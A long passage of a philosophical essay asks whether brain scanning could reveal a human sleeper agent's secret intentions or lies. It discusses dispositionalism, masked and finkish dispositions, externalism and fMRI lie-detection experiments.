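Schwitzgebel illustrates this view with Rudolfo, a space alien who settles in the United States and becomes a tax attorney. Rudolfo files his clients' returns by 15 April, feels anxious when one of them might miss the deadline, and concludes that anyone who filed on 1 April was on time. The example suggests that we don't need to dissect or scan him to learn whether he believes that taxes are due on 15 April.

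A representationalist who doesn't require Rudolfo to have a particular inner architecture has conceded that the right dispositions are enough for belief, which makes the claim about architecture irrelevant. One who does require it must hold that nobody yet knows whether Rudolfo has the belief, despite everything he does and feels. If the scan then showed the wrong architecture, people would need a new word for what Rudolfo and human believers have in common. Schwitzgebel thinks the new word would be more useful than "belief", and would probably capture what people had meant by "belief" all along.

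In a reverse case, Schwitzgebel imagines that a 22nd-century scanner finds a sentence stored in Andi's brain that means giraffes are born six feet tall. Andi would guess three feet at most, and would be surprised if a zookeeper told her otherwise. It seems wrong to say she believes the stored sentence.

Suppose an intelligence officer agreed to the postcard plan twenty years ago but has since turned against it so completely that he would burn the card. A scan might find every detail of the plan in his brain, but on Schwitzgebel's view he no longer intends to carry it out. A representationalist can agree, because the plan may now be a memory instead of an intention, but then has to explain what makes it a memory. The natural explanation is that the officer no longer uses it to decide what to do.

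Putnam's polio example suggests a way to resist the argument about Rudolfo. If doctors could discover that patients with every symptom of polio lacked the disease, cognitive scientists might discover that a creature with every outward and inward sign of belief lacked beliefs. One reader of Schwitzgebel's blog made a similar objection about dolphins, which people might take for fish until they learn more. Schwitzgebel replied that people could have gone on calling whales fish, and that they still use "fruit" in a way that doesn't match biology. Moore and Botterill object to the theory more broadly in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* (2023), where they argue that the older dispositionalism still fails with Schwitzgebel's additions.

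Schwitzgebel thinks the choice between the two definitions depends on what people want to use the word "belief" for. In *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, he observes that someone who asks whether a friend finds plaid dungarees hideous wants to know what to buy her, and what she is privately thinking about a boyfriend who wears them. The layout of her brain matters only so far as it affects these things. A counter-intelligence service has much the same interest in its officers. But this is an argument about which definition is more useful, so scientific discoveries could weaken it. In the comments on *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022), Schwitzgebel grants that if the stored-representation theory turned out to describe the mind perfectly, scientists would have a stronger reason to define belief in its terms.

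Even if Schwitzgebel is right about Rudolfo, a scan might still be a good way to find out whether a man intends treason. The argument is about what makes it true that he intends it, which is a separate question from how anyone could find out. Readers of the story learn all of Rudolfo's dispositions at the start, but an examiner never has that information. A service that knew all its officers' dispositions would know what each of them would do with the postcard and wouldn't need a scanner.

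### The physical basis of the sleeper's disposition

The two officers already differ in their dispositions, although they have always behaved alike. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no actual behaviour ever seems necessary for an object to have the dispositions it has. A toughened window and an ordinary one can both stand for a century without a scratch, yet a hard enough blow would crumble the toughened pane into small, blunt pieces and break the ordinary one into jagged shards. We can tell them apart without hitting them, because toughening leaves stresses in the glass that are visible under polarised light.

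The sleeper would copy the files if the postcard came, while his colleague would wonder who had sent it. If their circumstances don't explain this difference, something in their brains presumably does, and it is there before the card arrives. A sufficiently fine instrument could in principle detect it. Schwitzgebel accepts that the brain is responsible for such patterns in human beings. Philosophers have imagined dispositions with no physical basis, as in his story about aliens made entirely of undifferentiated balsa wood who value molybdenum over gold, but these are thought experiments about what is conceivable.

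A dispositionalist can agree that a scanner could find something in the brain that underlies an intention, but has no reason to expect a discrete item such as a stored plan. The basis of the intention might be spread across the brain and also support many innocent tendencies. Schwitzgebel compares the demand for a stored belief to insisting that every extravert must have an internal switch set to "E". Brain structures surely help to explain why extraverts behave as they do, but they need not resemble a switch.

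The basis of the intention would also be hard to recognise. Any two brains differ in many ways that have nothing to do with loyalty; one officer may speak Portuguese and the other play the cello. An examiner comparing their scans would have to know which differences would lead an officer to copy files, just as glassmakers know which stresses matter because people have broken a lot of glass.

### Masks, finks and suppressed reactions

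The obvious way to test for a disposition is to apply the stimulus and watch the response. This test is based on what philosophers call the simple conditional analysis, according to which a thing is disposed to respond to a stimulus in a certain way if and only if it would respond that way if exposed to the stimulus. On this analysis, a glass is fragile if and only if it would break if struck, and an officer is disposed to react to the harbour if and only if he would react if he saw it.

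The wrapped glass is an awkward case for this analysis because its packing masks its fragility. In 1994 the philosopher C. B. Martin described another kind of counterexample, using a device he called an electro-fink. The device is attached to a dead wire and makes it live the instant a conductor touches it. The analysis wrongly counts the untouched wire as live, because current would flow if a conductor touched it. The device can also work in reverse, making a live wire go dead on contact.

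Philosophers call a disposition "finkish" if the stimulus that ought to reveal it would remove it instead. In an example from David Lewis, a sorcerer is fond of a fragile glass and would cast a spell to toughen it as soon as anyone struck it. The glass is fragile now, but it would not break if struck. Packing would also prevent the damage, but it would leave the glass fragile.

A sleeper agent who does sums in his head while the examiner shows him postcards is masking his disposition to react to the harbour. He still has that disposition, and he still intends to copy the files, but the arithmetic keeps the reaction from showing. A blank result therefore means little unless the examiner can rule out such tricks, perhaps by letting him see the harbour postcard when he isn't expecting a test.

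Finkish cases sound more far-fetched, but a cautious spy could produce one. Suppose the sleeper has resolved to abandon his plan for good if his service ever orders him into a scanner. On Monday he still intends to copy the files. On Tuesday the order comes and he gives up the plan. Wednesday's scan correctly finds no intention to copy the files, but that is no evidence of what he intended on Monday. A case like Martin's dead wire is also possible. A loyal officer might be so offended by an accusation that from then on he would accept a foreign offer, in which case the investigation would have created the disposition it was meant to detect.

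Lewis repaired the analysis by saying, roughly, that a glass is fragile if it has some intrinsic property, such as its molecular structure, that would cause it to break if someone struck it and it kept that property for long enough. The sorcerer's glass counts as fragile because it would break if it kept its present structure when struck. The repair does not help with masks, since the wrapped glass keeps its structure and survives anyway. Adding "unless something interferes" makes the analysis almost trivially true without a list of what counts as interference. Schwitzgebel leaves the technical question open and relies on people's practised judgement about which failures to excuse.

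Lewis's idea is still encouraging for scanning. If fragility depends on a property the glass has now, someone who could inspect that property would not need to strike the glass, and neither the packing nor the sorcerer would matter. Similarly, the sleeper could not use mental arithmetic to hide his intention from an instrument that could read its physical basis. But fMRI and EEG record brain activity, so an examiner using them usually has to provoke a reaction, which the sleeper can try to suppress.

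### Why one sleeper's scan may not help to find the next

Even an examiner who had found the physical basis of one sleeper's intention might not find the same thing in another's brain. Glasses and china cups are both fragile, but china contains crystals and ordinary glass does not. In *The Nature of Mental States*, Putnam used this kind of point, which philosophers call multiple realisability, against the theory that every type of mental state is a type of brain state. Octopuses and mammals can both be hungry, but their nervous systems are so different that hunger probably takes a different physical form in each.

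Two human brains are much more alike than a human brain and an octopus brain, so the objection is weaker within one species. Putnam himself relied on this likeness when he argued that a code that worked on ordinary people would also work on pretenders with human brains. Only experiments can show how far the similarity goes. For actors' emotions, it was close enough that a program trained on other people's scans did only somewhat worse than one trained on the actor's own.

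Secret intentions may well vary more than emotions do in how different people's brains sustain them. Two sleeper agents might both be disposed to copy files on the day a certain card arrives, though one has rehearsed the plan in words and the other has only a mental picture of a harbour. If an intelligence service caught the first agent and scanned him thoroughly, it might learn how his brain sustains the intention and still be unable to recognise it in the second.

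How serious this is depends on whether researchers can find a pattern that reliably accompanies such intentions in many different people. If they could, a dispositionalist would have every reason to use it to predict what someone would do. But suppose the pattern appeared in an officer who would take the postcard straight to his superiors, and who felt and reasoned as a loyal man does. A dispositionalist would have to conclude that he was loyal and that the scan had misled his examiners. The examiners would seldom know enough about his dispositions to reach that conclusion, so in practice they might be right to investigate him.

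## Whether a scan can reveal more than the behaviour used to calibrate it

Representationalists and dispositionalists can agree that something in the sleeper's brain makes him likely to copy the files. They disagree about what makes his mental state an intention to copy the files rather than, say, to burn them. For representationalists, it depends on a stored item, what causes it and what the brain does with it, while for dispositionalists it depends on everything the man would do, feel and conclude.

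They also disagree about whether evidence from his brain could ever overrule his conduct. Both can let it overrule his record, because a treacherous person can have a spotless record, but only a representationalist can let it overrule the full pattern of his dispositions. A simpler reason to doubt that a scan could overrule even the record is that people have to use behaviour to find out what a scan means.

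### The calibration argument

The labels on a decoder's training recordings come from what volunteers said, what they did, or what the researchers told them to do. This suggests an argument against scanning:

1. A decoder learns what brain patterns mean from people's reports and actions.
2. Its verdicts are therefore only as trustworthy as reports and actions are.
3. So when a verdict conflicts with what a person says and does, we should go by what he says and does.

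The legal scholars Michael Pardo and Dennis Patterson make a related philosophical argument in *Minds, Brains, and Law* (2013). Levy explains in *Is Neurolaw Conceptually Confused?* (2014) that they treat behaviour as the "measure" of a mental state, which settles whether words like "know" and "lie" apply. They treat a brain scan as at most a "measurement", or evidence that the words apply. If researchers identified lying with a certain brain state, and someone in that state plainly told the truth, the researchers would on this view have to reject that identification.

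Pardo and Patterson accept that people can know things without showing it, so they are not behaviourists. But they imagine a defendant whose brain activity supposedly amounts to knowing some fact about a crime, although he can do nothing that would count as showing that knowledge. They ask what could justify saying that he knows it.

### Why a calibrated instrument can correct its source

The makers of the first thermometers had little except their sense of touch to check them against. An instrument that gave a higher reading for snow than for boiling water would have been useless. Yet people rightly came to trust thermometers over their hands. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in lukewarm water, it feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. The thermometer gives a single reading and also helps explain why the two hands feel different temperatures.

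The second step of the calibration argument does not account for this possibility. A decoder trained on honest volunteers depends on what those volunteers said, not on what the sleeper says, so its output could contradict his statements without casting doubt on the decoder.

The volunteers' labels do not have to be perfect either. Suppose 100 of 1,000 training scans have the wrong label because people lost concentration. If the mistakes are random, they make the pattern harder to detect but do not remove it, and a decoder with enough data may label new scans more accurately than the volunteers labelled theirs. But if the mistakes are systematic, the decoder will learn them too.

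Science has often replaced the signs by which people first recognised something. *Neural Lie Detection, Criterial Change, and Ordinary Language* (Nadelhoffer, 2010) discusses Wittgenstein's distinction between criteria, which help fix what a word means, and symptoms, which experience has shown to accompany the criteria. Fever, shivering and a sore throat were once criteria for flu, but they became symptoms when scientists began to understand the disease. Nadelhoffer sees no reason why brain states could not replace behaviour as criteria in a similar way.

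Levy makes a similar point about gold, which people could identify long before they discovered its atomic number. We likewise use behaviour to identify what we mean by memory, but research might show that some neural process is a better guide to whether a person has a memory than what he says. Pardo and Patterson's defendant might then have a memory that he can't retrieve, as people do when a name is on the tip of their tongue. Levy doesn't claim that brain evidence must always override behaviour. If chemists found some H2O that would not freeze at 0 °C, they might simply have to decide whether to call it water.

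Levy's own example of how brain evidence might override testimony is addiction. Some addicts say they judge that they shouldn't take a drug even as they take it. Levy suggests that drug cues disturb the brain's dopamine signals and briefly change the addict's judgement, so that at that moment she thinks taking it is best. Her behaviour fits either account, and he thinks neuroscience might settle which is right. He calls the hypothesis speculative, and in 2014 he thought the research on brain-based lie detection was not yet reliable enough for the courts. A dispositionalist could accept this example, because the scan would override only what the addict says about herself, not everything she is disposed to do and think.

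A security service that wants to catch spies can ignore much of this dispute. As Nadelhoffer points out, nobody thinks a lie is the same thing as a raised heart rate. The heart rate only has to accompany lying often enough to be useful, and so does a pattern in the brain.

### The assumption about liars and volunteers

For a decoder to detect deception, the pattern of brain activity that researchers learned to recognise in cooperative volunteers has to mean the same thing in someone who is trying to deceive them. A thermometer depends on a similar assumption, that mercury expands in bathwater just as it did in the workshop where the thermometer was made.

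There are reasons to doubt that a scan can reveal more than the behaviour used to calibrate it. *fMRI and Lie Detection* reports that many researchers question whether a volunteer who says something false because the experimenter told him to is lying at all. If he isn't, every "lie" label in the training data is wrong in the same way, and more data of the same kind won't correct the error. A lie that someone first told years ago or has often repeated, such as a sleeper agent's twenty-year-old cover story, might also look different in the brain from a fresh one.

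Researchers could check the assumption by scanning people with real secrets and waiting for the truth to emerge, such as through a confession or an intercepted letter. This would still rely on behaviour, but on other people's later behaviour, so it would not be circular. However, it would count as liars only those who were eventually found out. An intelligence service most needs a scanner to catch the spies who never give themselves away, and their scans would be labelled "loyal" in the data.

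Putnam's argument about the pretenders suggests also checking whether the decoded thoughts make sense and contain details that an investigator can confirm. A lie detector's output cannot be checked this way because it is a single word, "lie" or "truth", and a wrong answer looks just like a right one.

### What would count as reading a mind

Rathkopf, Heinrichs and Heinrichs (2022), in *Can we read minds by imaging brains?*, accept that decoders learn from behaviour but deny that this disqualifies them. They allow researchers to train a decoder on anything volunteers say or do, and their two main restrictions apply only to tests of the finished decoder.

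The first condition for mind reading is that it must not rely on words or other conventional signs that the subject produces on purpose. Some researchers have hoped to help paralysed patients communicate by having them count backwards from 100 for "yes" and imagine a placid lake for "no", while a device measures activity in a language area of the brain. Rathkopf and colleagues don't count this as mind reading, because the patient is sending a message in an agreed code.

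The second restriction is that the program making the prediction may use only neural data, not behavioural data such as how long volunteers took to press a button.

A lie test in which the sleeper answers questions aloud seems to break the first rule. If the decoder labels his "no" a lie, the examiner still needs to know that he said "no" to infer what he believes. Showing him the harbour postcard while he stays silent in the scanner would satisfy both rules. The rules are useful for finding out what brain data add, because a program that used both the scan and his bank statements might do well even if the scan contributed nothing. An intelligence service has no particular reason to follow them, and would sensibly consider both kinds of evidence.

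In full, Rathkopf and colleagues define mind reading as discerning mental content from a prediction about some property of an experiment, within these restrictions. Even a decoder that can tell whether a volunteer is looking at a face or a house meets this definition, so they conclude that neuroscientists have been reading minds for twenty years. They considered requiring the information to be wholly private, as two neuroscientists had proposed, but objected that nobody could then check whether a reading was right. Instead, they describe four dimensions along which mind reading can improve. They leave out accuracy because some decoders already score nearly 100% on easy tasks.

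Granularity is how finely a decoder distinguishes between thoughts. Telling 1,000 photographs apart is more impressive than telling 500 apart. But thoughts can always be more complicated than the options a decoder chooses from. A person who sees a chair may think "chair", or "Barcelona chair", or that Mies van der Rohe designed it in 1929.

A decoder's generalisability is how far the test can differ from the training before the decoder stops working. One group trained a decoder on blind people and used it to identify the kinds of sound sighted people were hearing, but it had only four kinds to choose from. Rathkopf and colleagues expect such trade-offs between generalisability and detail to be unavoidable. That would make the sleeper harder to find, because the examiner needs a detailed reading from an uncooperative stranger.

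A decoded thought is independent of the stimulus to the extent that it comes from the person rather than from what researchers show them. Naming the obscure painter someone happened to be daydreaming about would be impressive, but it would be hard to confirm that the name was right. In one experiment, volunteers wore cameras for three weeks. Weeks later, a decoder could tell almost perfectly from their brain activity which pictures came from their own cameras and which came from other people's. Researchers knew the correct answers from the cameras, not from the volunteers' testimony. They can therefore check a decoder against something other than behaviour in the scanner, although a camera cannot record a secret intention.

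The last dimension is independence from background knowledge. If a psychic asks a client about someone with a common local name, and the client knows such a person, the psychic has not read the client's mind. Rainey (2024), in *Rights and Wrongs in Talk of Mind-Reading Technology*, raises a similar doubt about a decoder that produced text from the brain activity of people listening to podcasts. Its language model had been trained on other episodes of the same shows, so their familiar style would have made the words easier to guess. An examiner who already suspects a plot involving a postcard runs the same risk, since the scan result may reflect his own suspicion.

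### The frog and the fly

Even when a decoder is highly accurate, it can be unclear what it has detected. Philosophers often illustrate the problem with a frog. Certain cells in a frog's visual system respond to small, dark, moving objects, and the frog snaps at those objects. They are usually flies, but the frog will also snap at a black pellet thrown past it, so it is unclear whether the signal in its brain means "fly" or "small black dot".

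The theory that a signal means whatever causes it can't be right in general, because creatures can be wrong about things. Under that theory, the frog's signal would mean "fly or pellet", and a frog that swallowed a pellet would have made no mistake. This is Fodor's disjunction problem, which also arose for the postcard and the similar-looking photographs.

One proposed solution is that the signal means "fly" because the frog's ancestors survived by catching flies. Fodor replied that almost every small black dot in the ancestral pond was a fly, so snapping at dots would have fed them equally well. His own solution was that the wrong causes depend on the right one. A horse on a dark night makes someone think "cow" only because cows make him think "cow", and the reverse isn't true. By this test the frog's signal probably means "small black dot", since flies set it off only because they look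 like dots.

Neuroscientists have a similar worry about decoders. Rathkopf and colleagues discuss an example in which a decoder uses activity in one brain region to identify whether someone is watching an action film or a romantic comedy. The region might represent film genres, or it might respond to the greater visual energy of action films. Rathkopf and colleagues say that the decoding is still mind reading, because one can learn what a person is watching without learning what a brain region is for.

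Relying on a decoder is reasonable when the test resembles the training, but riskier in counter-intelligence. A decoder trained to flag people who are planning a betrayal may instead detect secrecy or fear of discovery, if these accompanied betrayal in every training example. It might then flag an officer who is planning a surprise party or hiding an illness from his employers. Researchers can rule out these alternatives by testing the decoder on people who are secretive or afraid of discovery but aren't planning a betrayal. They can't test every such case, but they can test the ones most likely to get a loyal officer into trouble.

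Finding sentences of Mentalese would not remove all the ambiguity, because someone would have to translate them, and Rathkopf and colleagues expect that different translations might be equally defensible. They would not allow the examiner to settle the matter by asking the subject, because that would break their first rule. A subject who was a spy might also lie.

### Twin Earth

The frog's signal has several possible meanings within one environment. A different problem arises if externalism is true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* defines externalism as the position that mental contents (what thoughts are about) depend on items in the outside world.

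Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, argued that meanings "just ain't in the head". He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is almost exactly like ours. The liquid in its seas and taps looks and tastes like water, quenches thirst and is called "water", but it has a different chemical formula, which Putnam abbreviated to XYZ. Oscar lives on Earth and has a double on Twin Earth, at a time before anyone on either planet knew any chemistry. The two are alike in every detail, if we ignore the H2O in human brains. Yet Oscar's word "water" refers to H2O, and his double's refers to XYZ.

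Other philosophers extended the argument to thoughts, and Putnam came to agree with them. When Oscar wants a glass of water, he wants H2O, although he has never heard of it. His double wants something else. A scanner would record the same thing in both men, so it could not reveal the difference in what they want.

In *Neurorights versus Externalism about Mental Content*, Rainey applies this argument and two others to brain scanning. Tyler Burge argued that the content of a belief about arthritis depends partly on how other people use the word "arthritis", so two people with identical brains could hold different beliefs if their communities used the word differently. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a notebook can be part of someone's memory if he relies on it as other people rely on their brains. On that view, if a sleeper agent relies on a cookery book in which he has written his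 contact's address, his belief about the address is partly in the book, where a search of his flat would find it but a brain scan would not. Rainey concludes that scientists can use brain data to predict mental states but not to read them.

The distinction between reading and predicting may matter little to a service that only wants to know what an officer will do. Brain data can still be useful if externalism is true, and Levy defends neural evidence while accepting that the mind depends partly on things outside the brain. But an examiner also has to know something about the subject's surroundings and history. He usually knows this already, because he and the subject live on the same planet, speak the same language and drink the same water. These shared facts are built into the labels used to train the decoder. If Oscar's double visited Earth, a decoder trained here would wrongly classify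 him as longing for water.

Philosophy Now's *Good News from Neurology* says that even a perfect "cerebroscope" could never recover the content of a person's thoughts, because that content depends on the person's history. This is true of the machine by itself, but its operator could look up the history.

### What the twins have in common

Another reply is that thoughts have two kinds of content. Oscar and his double both reach for a glass when they are thirsty and both expect rain from dark clouds, so they seem to think alike in some way. Philosophers call what they share narrow content. *Mind and meaning* (Jackson and Rey, 1998) describes it as what people who are identical "from the skin in" would share across different environments. Their wide content can still differ, as when one thinks about H2O and the other about XYZ.

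Fodor suggested in the 1980s that narrow content works like a mathematical function from a thinker's surroundings to wide content. Oscar's thought is about H2O on Earth, but it would be about XYZ if he had grown up on Twin Earth. On this account, an examiner with a good enough scanner could in principle find the function, and would then supply the surroundings.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* describes as controversial both whether narrow content exists and what sort of content it would be. It is certainly hard to put into words. "The clear stuff in rivers" fails because "river" may also refer to different things on the two planets. Fodor himself later decided that psychology could manage without narrow content. But an examiner doesn't need a complete theory of it to see that two people with identical brains will make the same movements in the same situation.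 What an officer shares with his double is therefore enough to predict whether he will go to the filing cabinet.

### The officer who serves the wrong country

Real spies can be mistaken about whom they work for. Spyscape's *False Flags* describes West German civil servants who gave classified documents to East German agents, believing they were helping peace groups. It also quotes Jack Barsky, a former KGB sleeper agent, on right-wing radicals who informed for the Soviets while thinking their contact worked for a Western ally such as Israel. Intelligence services call this false-flag recruitment.

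Suppose an officer, Paul, has agreed to give files to Luc, who says he works for French intelligence but actually works for Moscow. Paul loves France, considers it an ally and thinks his own government should share more with it.

A perfect scan, perfectly interpreted, would reveal that Paul plans to meet Luc on Thursday, knows he is breaking the law, and believes he is helping France. It would show no wish to help Russia. If his examiners asked whether he worked for Russia, he would say no, and the scan would show that he believed his answer. The answer would be false but not a lie, so a flawless lie detector would clear him if the examiners asked only about Russia.

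The scan would not reveal where the files end up. Another recruit, whose Luc really is French, could have a brain identical to Paul's on the morning of the handover. The two recruits differ less than Oscar and his double do, because both learned the word "France" in the ordinary way and both believe they are working for France, though Paul's belief is false. The wide content of their thoughts differs only when they are thinking about Luc himself, since they have met different men. Most of what the scan misses is therefore a fact that Paul doesn't know either, and his service could discover it by following Luc home.

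The scan would be more useful for comparing Paul with a colleague who has the same record and the same Thursday appointment but knows that Luc is Russian. Nothing in their conduct so far distinguishes them, but their beliefs differ. A dispositionalist would add that they also differ in what they would do next, because Paul would be horrified to learn the truth and would probably stop. His service might find this out by telling him who Luc works for and watching his reaction. But Paul would then know, and if the service had hoped to send false documents to Moscow through him, it would now need his cooperation.

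## Whether lying has a recognisable pattern in the brain

Neuroscientists who tried to detect lies with fMRI hoped that telling a lie, whatever it is about, makes the brain do something that telling the truth does not. They were not trying to read anyone's beliefs. If they were right, Paul's service could ask his better-informed colleague whether Luc works for France and look for the sign of a lie when the colleague says yes, without having to decode what the colleague thinks of Luc.

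The usual reason to expect a recognisable pattern in the brain is that lying takes extra work. The review *Advanced neuroimaging and criminal interrogation in lie detection* describes a basic assumption of the field, that the truth comes naturally and a liar has to hold it back. The liar also has to invent another answer and remember both versions in case of further questions. Rissman and Murphy (2024) associate deceptive answers with heightened arousal and with the mental conflict of suppressing a true answer while producing a false one. The polygraph responds to the arousal, but researchers hoped that fMRI would detect the conflict. That would be an advantage, because even a calm liar has to do this work, whereas a frightened innocent person does not. Setionago (2026), in *Brain signals can reveal when a person is preparing*, reports on an experiment suggesting that even anticipating a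 lie takes a distinct, detectable effort.

### From group averages to individual answers

The first fMRI experiments on lying appeared in the early 2000s. In one of them, Daniel Langleben's group at the University of Pennsylvania gave volunteers two playing cards each and told them to deny having one and admit to having the other. The volunteers then looked at a series of cards in the scanner, and the researchers compared their brain activity during lies and true answers. F. Andrew Kozel and his colleagues made the lie a little more realistic. Their volunteers "stole" a ring or a watch from a drawer, hid it in a locker and then denied having taken either.

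Most of these studies averaged their results over many answers and many people, and an average difference may reveal little about an individual. Men are taller than women on average, for example, but height alone is not a reliable way to tell a person's sex.

The averages did show some consistency. *fMRI and Lie Detection* describes a 2014 meta-analysis that pooled 28 comparisons of lying with truth-telling from 23 studies. Several regions were more active during lying than during truth-telling, and this happened more often than chance would explain. These regions included the inferior parietal lobe, the anterior insula and parts of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. But no region was active in all or nearly all of the studies.

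In *Telling the truth from lie in individual subjects with fast event-related fMRI* (2005), Langleben and his colleagues tried to distinguish lies from truths in individuals rather than across groups. They argued that the method's practical value would depend on how well it separated single lies from single truths in one person. They reported 78% accuracy, and a machine-learning analysis of the same data raised this to 88%. However, the volunteers had to press the button that went with the truth much less often than the one that went with a lie, so both figures may partly reflect the difference between rare and common button presses.

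fMRI results from the same person can also vary from one session to the next. Meier, Ray and colleagues, in *Meta-analytic connectivity modelling of deception-related brain regions* (2021), cite an average test-retest reliability of 0.397 for fMRI during tasks, where 1 means perfect consistency. Averaging over a large group smooths out much of this variation, but an examiner testing one suspect can't do that.

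Two American companies, No Lie MRI and Cephos, began selling fMRI lie tests in 2006. No Lie MRI recommended its service for uses ranging from fighting insurance fraud to reducing the risks of dating. Rusconi and Mitchener-Nissen (2013), in *Prospects of functional magnetic resonance imaging as lie detector*, found that nearly every article by researchers without a stake in the business admitted that the method was not ready for criminal courts.

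### Why an active region does not prove a lie

The early experiments had people lie and recorded their brain activity. Lie detection works in the other direction, inferring from brain activity whether someone is lying. Neuroscientists call this reverse inference, and it is weak when many mental processes use the same brain region.

Suppose someone gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them lies, and one brain region becomes active during 90 of the lies. If it also becomes active during 45 of the 900 true answers, then two thirds of the answers that activate it are lies. If it becomes active during 450 of the true answers, only one in six is. Lying activates the region equally often in both cases, so the examiner also needs to know how often it becomes active when the person isn't lying.

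The brain regions that recur in lie experiments are also involved in many other mental tasks. *fMRI and Lie Detection* lists planning, holding information in mind, resisting distraction and paying attention. A truthful officer who is struggling to remember a date, or choosing his words carefully because his career is at stake, may be doing all of these things.

Some experiments have produced the supposed signs of lying when nobody was lying. In 2008 Jonathan Hakun and his colleagues asked three volunteers to pick a number, then showed them that number among others. In all three, frontal and parietal regions responded more strongly to the chosen number, both when the volunteers lied about it and when they just looked at it without answering. In 2012 Matthias Gamer's group had people memorise a banknote and a playing card, and found that seeing them again activated frontal and insular areas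 that earlier researchers had linked to lying. In both experiments, the scanner may have been detecting that an item was familiar or important. That would help an examiner find out whether a suspect recognises a picture of a harbour, but it would not show that the suspect was lying.

Lying may not be harder than telling the truth. In an experiment published in 2009, Joshua Greene and Joseph Paxton gave volunteers the chance to cheat for money. They said they were studying whether people could foresee the results of coin flips, and that the ability might improve when predictions were private and money was at stake. In some rounds, the volunteers made their predictions privately and reported afterwards whether they had been right. Greene and Paxton identified the cheats by their improbably high rate of reported wins. The cheats' prefrontal cortex was more active when they decided to lie, but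 more active still when they passed up the chance to lie and reported a loss. The honest volunteers showed no significant effect when they chose not to lie.

Honesty seems to have taken the cheats at least as much effort as lying, though it is unclear whether they were resisting temptation or just considering it. A detector that responded to effort might flag a habitual liar when he was telling the truth.

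Practice also makes lying easier. In 2003 Giorgio Ganis and his colleagues found that memorised lies produced less activity than unrehearsed ones in every region the researchers had linked to deception except one involved in memory. Lies rehearsed for years, such as a sleeper agent's cover story, may therefore be harder to detect with a scan.

### A lie decoder that also detected selfishness

A decoder that uses the pattern of activity across the whole brain doesn't depend on any one region, so it avoids the crudest kind of reverse inference. But it may still be unclear what the pattern reflects. *Distinguishing deception from its confounds* (Lee, Niu and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on this. It reports an experiment designed to find out what a lie decoder had learned.

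The researchers scanned 40 people and analysed the data from 33, excluding seven who had made the same choice almost every time. In each round, the volunteer saw two ways of sharing money with another person. Option A might give the volunteer $10 and the other person $7, while option B reversed the amounts. The other person had to choose an option without seeing the amounts. Before that choice, the volunteer sent either the message "Option A will earn you more money than B" or the same message with the letters swapped. One message was true, and the other was a lie that would earn the volunteer more if the other person believed it. Volunteers knew that people in earlier studies had followed the advice 78% of the time.

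The volunteers chose when to lie, so the experiment largely avoids the objection that an instructed lie isn't really a lie, although the researchers still decided which lies they could tell.

Lee and colleagues also had the volunteers play a control game with the same amounts of money, in which the messages only expressed a preference, such as "I prefer that you choose option A". A volunteer could be just as selfish in this game without lying. Volunteers recommended the option that was better for themselves in 61.9% of rounds in the control game, but in 54.6% when doing so meant lying.

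The researchers trained a decoder on the lies and truths of 32 people and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this until they had tested it on everyone. In the easier of two tests, they combined each person's lies into one brain image and their truths into another. The decoder told the two images apart for 26 of the 33 people (78.8%).

That result is less promising for lie detection than it sounds. The researchers had to know which answers were lies to make those images, and an examiner would be using the scan to find that out. The harder test, on single choices, is closer to what an examiner would need. The decoder's AUC on that test was only 56.6%, where guessing would give 50%.

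Lee and colleagues then applied the same decoder, with no further training, to the control game, which involved no lying. It separated selfish choices from generous ones almost as well as it had separated lies from truths. It classified 69.7% of the combined images correctly, and its AUC on single choices was 55.4%. Neither figure differed significantly from the corresponding figure for lying, although a study of 33 people could easily miss a small difference. The decoder did no better than chance at distinguishing lies from choices that were selfish but not deceptive.

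Much of what the decoder had learned to detect was therefore common to lying and selfishness. People doing either might have been weighing their own gain, guessing what the other person would do, or feeling uncomfortable about breaking a social norm. The example of the officer planning a surprise party raises the same problem, but here the researchers ran the control and confirmed it.

### Taking selfishness out of the signal

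The decoder might still have picked up some trace of lying alongside the selfishness. To find out, Lee and colleagues developed a correction they call dual-goal tuning, which requires the decoder to predict lies while doing no better than chance at predicting selfishness.

The decoder gives each voxel a weight, multiplies the voxel's activity by that weight, and adds up the results to get a score. Call the list of weights *b*. From the control game, the researchers calculated a second list, *C*, which records how strongly each voxel's activity rises or falls with selfish choices. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives a single number, *b·C*. If it is above zero, the decoder's score tends to rise with selfishness. The correction subtracts a scaled copy of *C* from *b*:

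*b*(new) = *b* − *k* × (*b·C* ÷ *C·C*) × *C*

The fraction measures how much of *C* there is in *b*. If *k* is 1, the formula removes all of it, and the new weights have no overall relationship with selfishness in the training data. A correction that works on the training data may not work on new people, so the researchers adjusted *k* until the decoder was no better than chance at predicting selfishness in people outside the training data.

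Suppose a decoder uses two voxels, with weights of 3 and 1, and selfishness raises the activity of both equally, so *C* is (1, 1). Then *b·C* is 4 and *C·C* is 2, so the formula (with *k* set to 1) subtracts 2 from each weight, leaving 1 and −1. The decoder now subtracts the second voxel's activity from the first's, so selfishness no longer changes the score. Lying still changes the score if it affects the two voxels differently.

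After the correction, the decoder distinguished lies from truths in single choices with an AUC of 56.0%, hardly lower than before, and its scores had almost no correlation with selfishness. It could also now distinguish lies from merely selfish choices, with an AUC of 53.3%. Lee and colleagues compare this last test, the most demanding one, to trying a pregnancy test on a group that includes people with certain cancers, which can raise the same hormone.

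They also tried three other corrections, including leaving out the voxels most closely linked to selfishness. None of the three separated lies from selfishness better than chance. Leaving out voxels works badly when the same voxel carries both signals, because it removes the signal for lying too.

The correction also changed which brain regions predicted lying. Activity in a visual area at the very back of the brain had predicted lies well, but no longer did once the researchers removed the part of the signal related to selfishness. Activity in the superior frontal gyrus, one of the regions that recur in the older studies, still predicted them.

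Lying probably leaves a trace that plain selfishness doesn't, at least in this game, but 53.3% is very close to guessing. The trace also may not be specific to lying. Lee and colleagues point out that only the deception game gave people a reason to think about whether a message was true, and that some of the remaining signal might come from this. Their method can only remove what the control game measures. Neither game made people afraid of prison, so an intelligence service would want a control for fear before using such a decoder to make decisions about an officer's career.

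### The comparison with the polygraph

A test can be useful without isolating lying itself, and fMRI might still improve on the polygraph. *Polygraphy and Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging in Lie Detection* (Langleben et al., 2016) compared the two methods on the same people.

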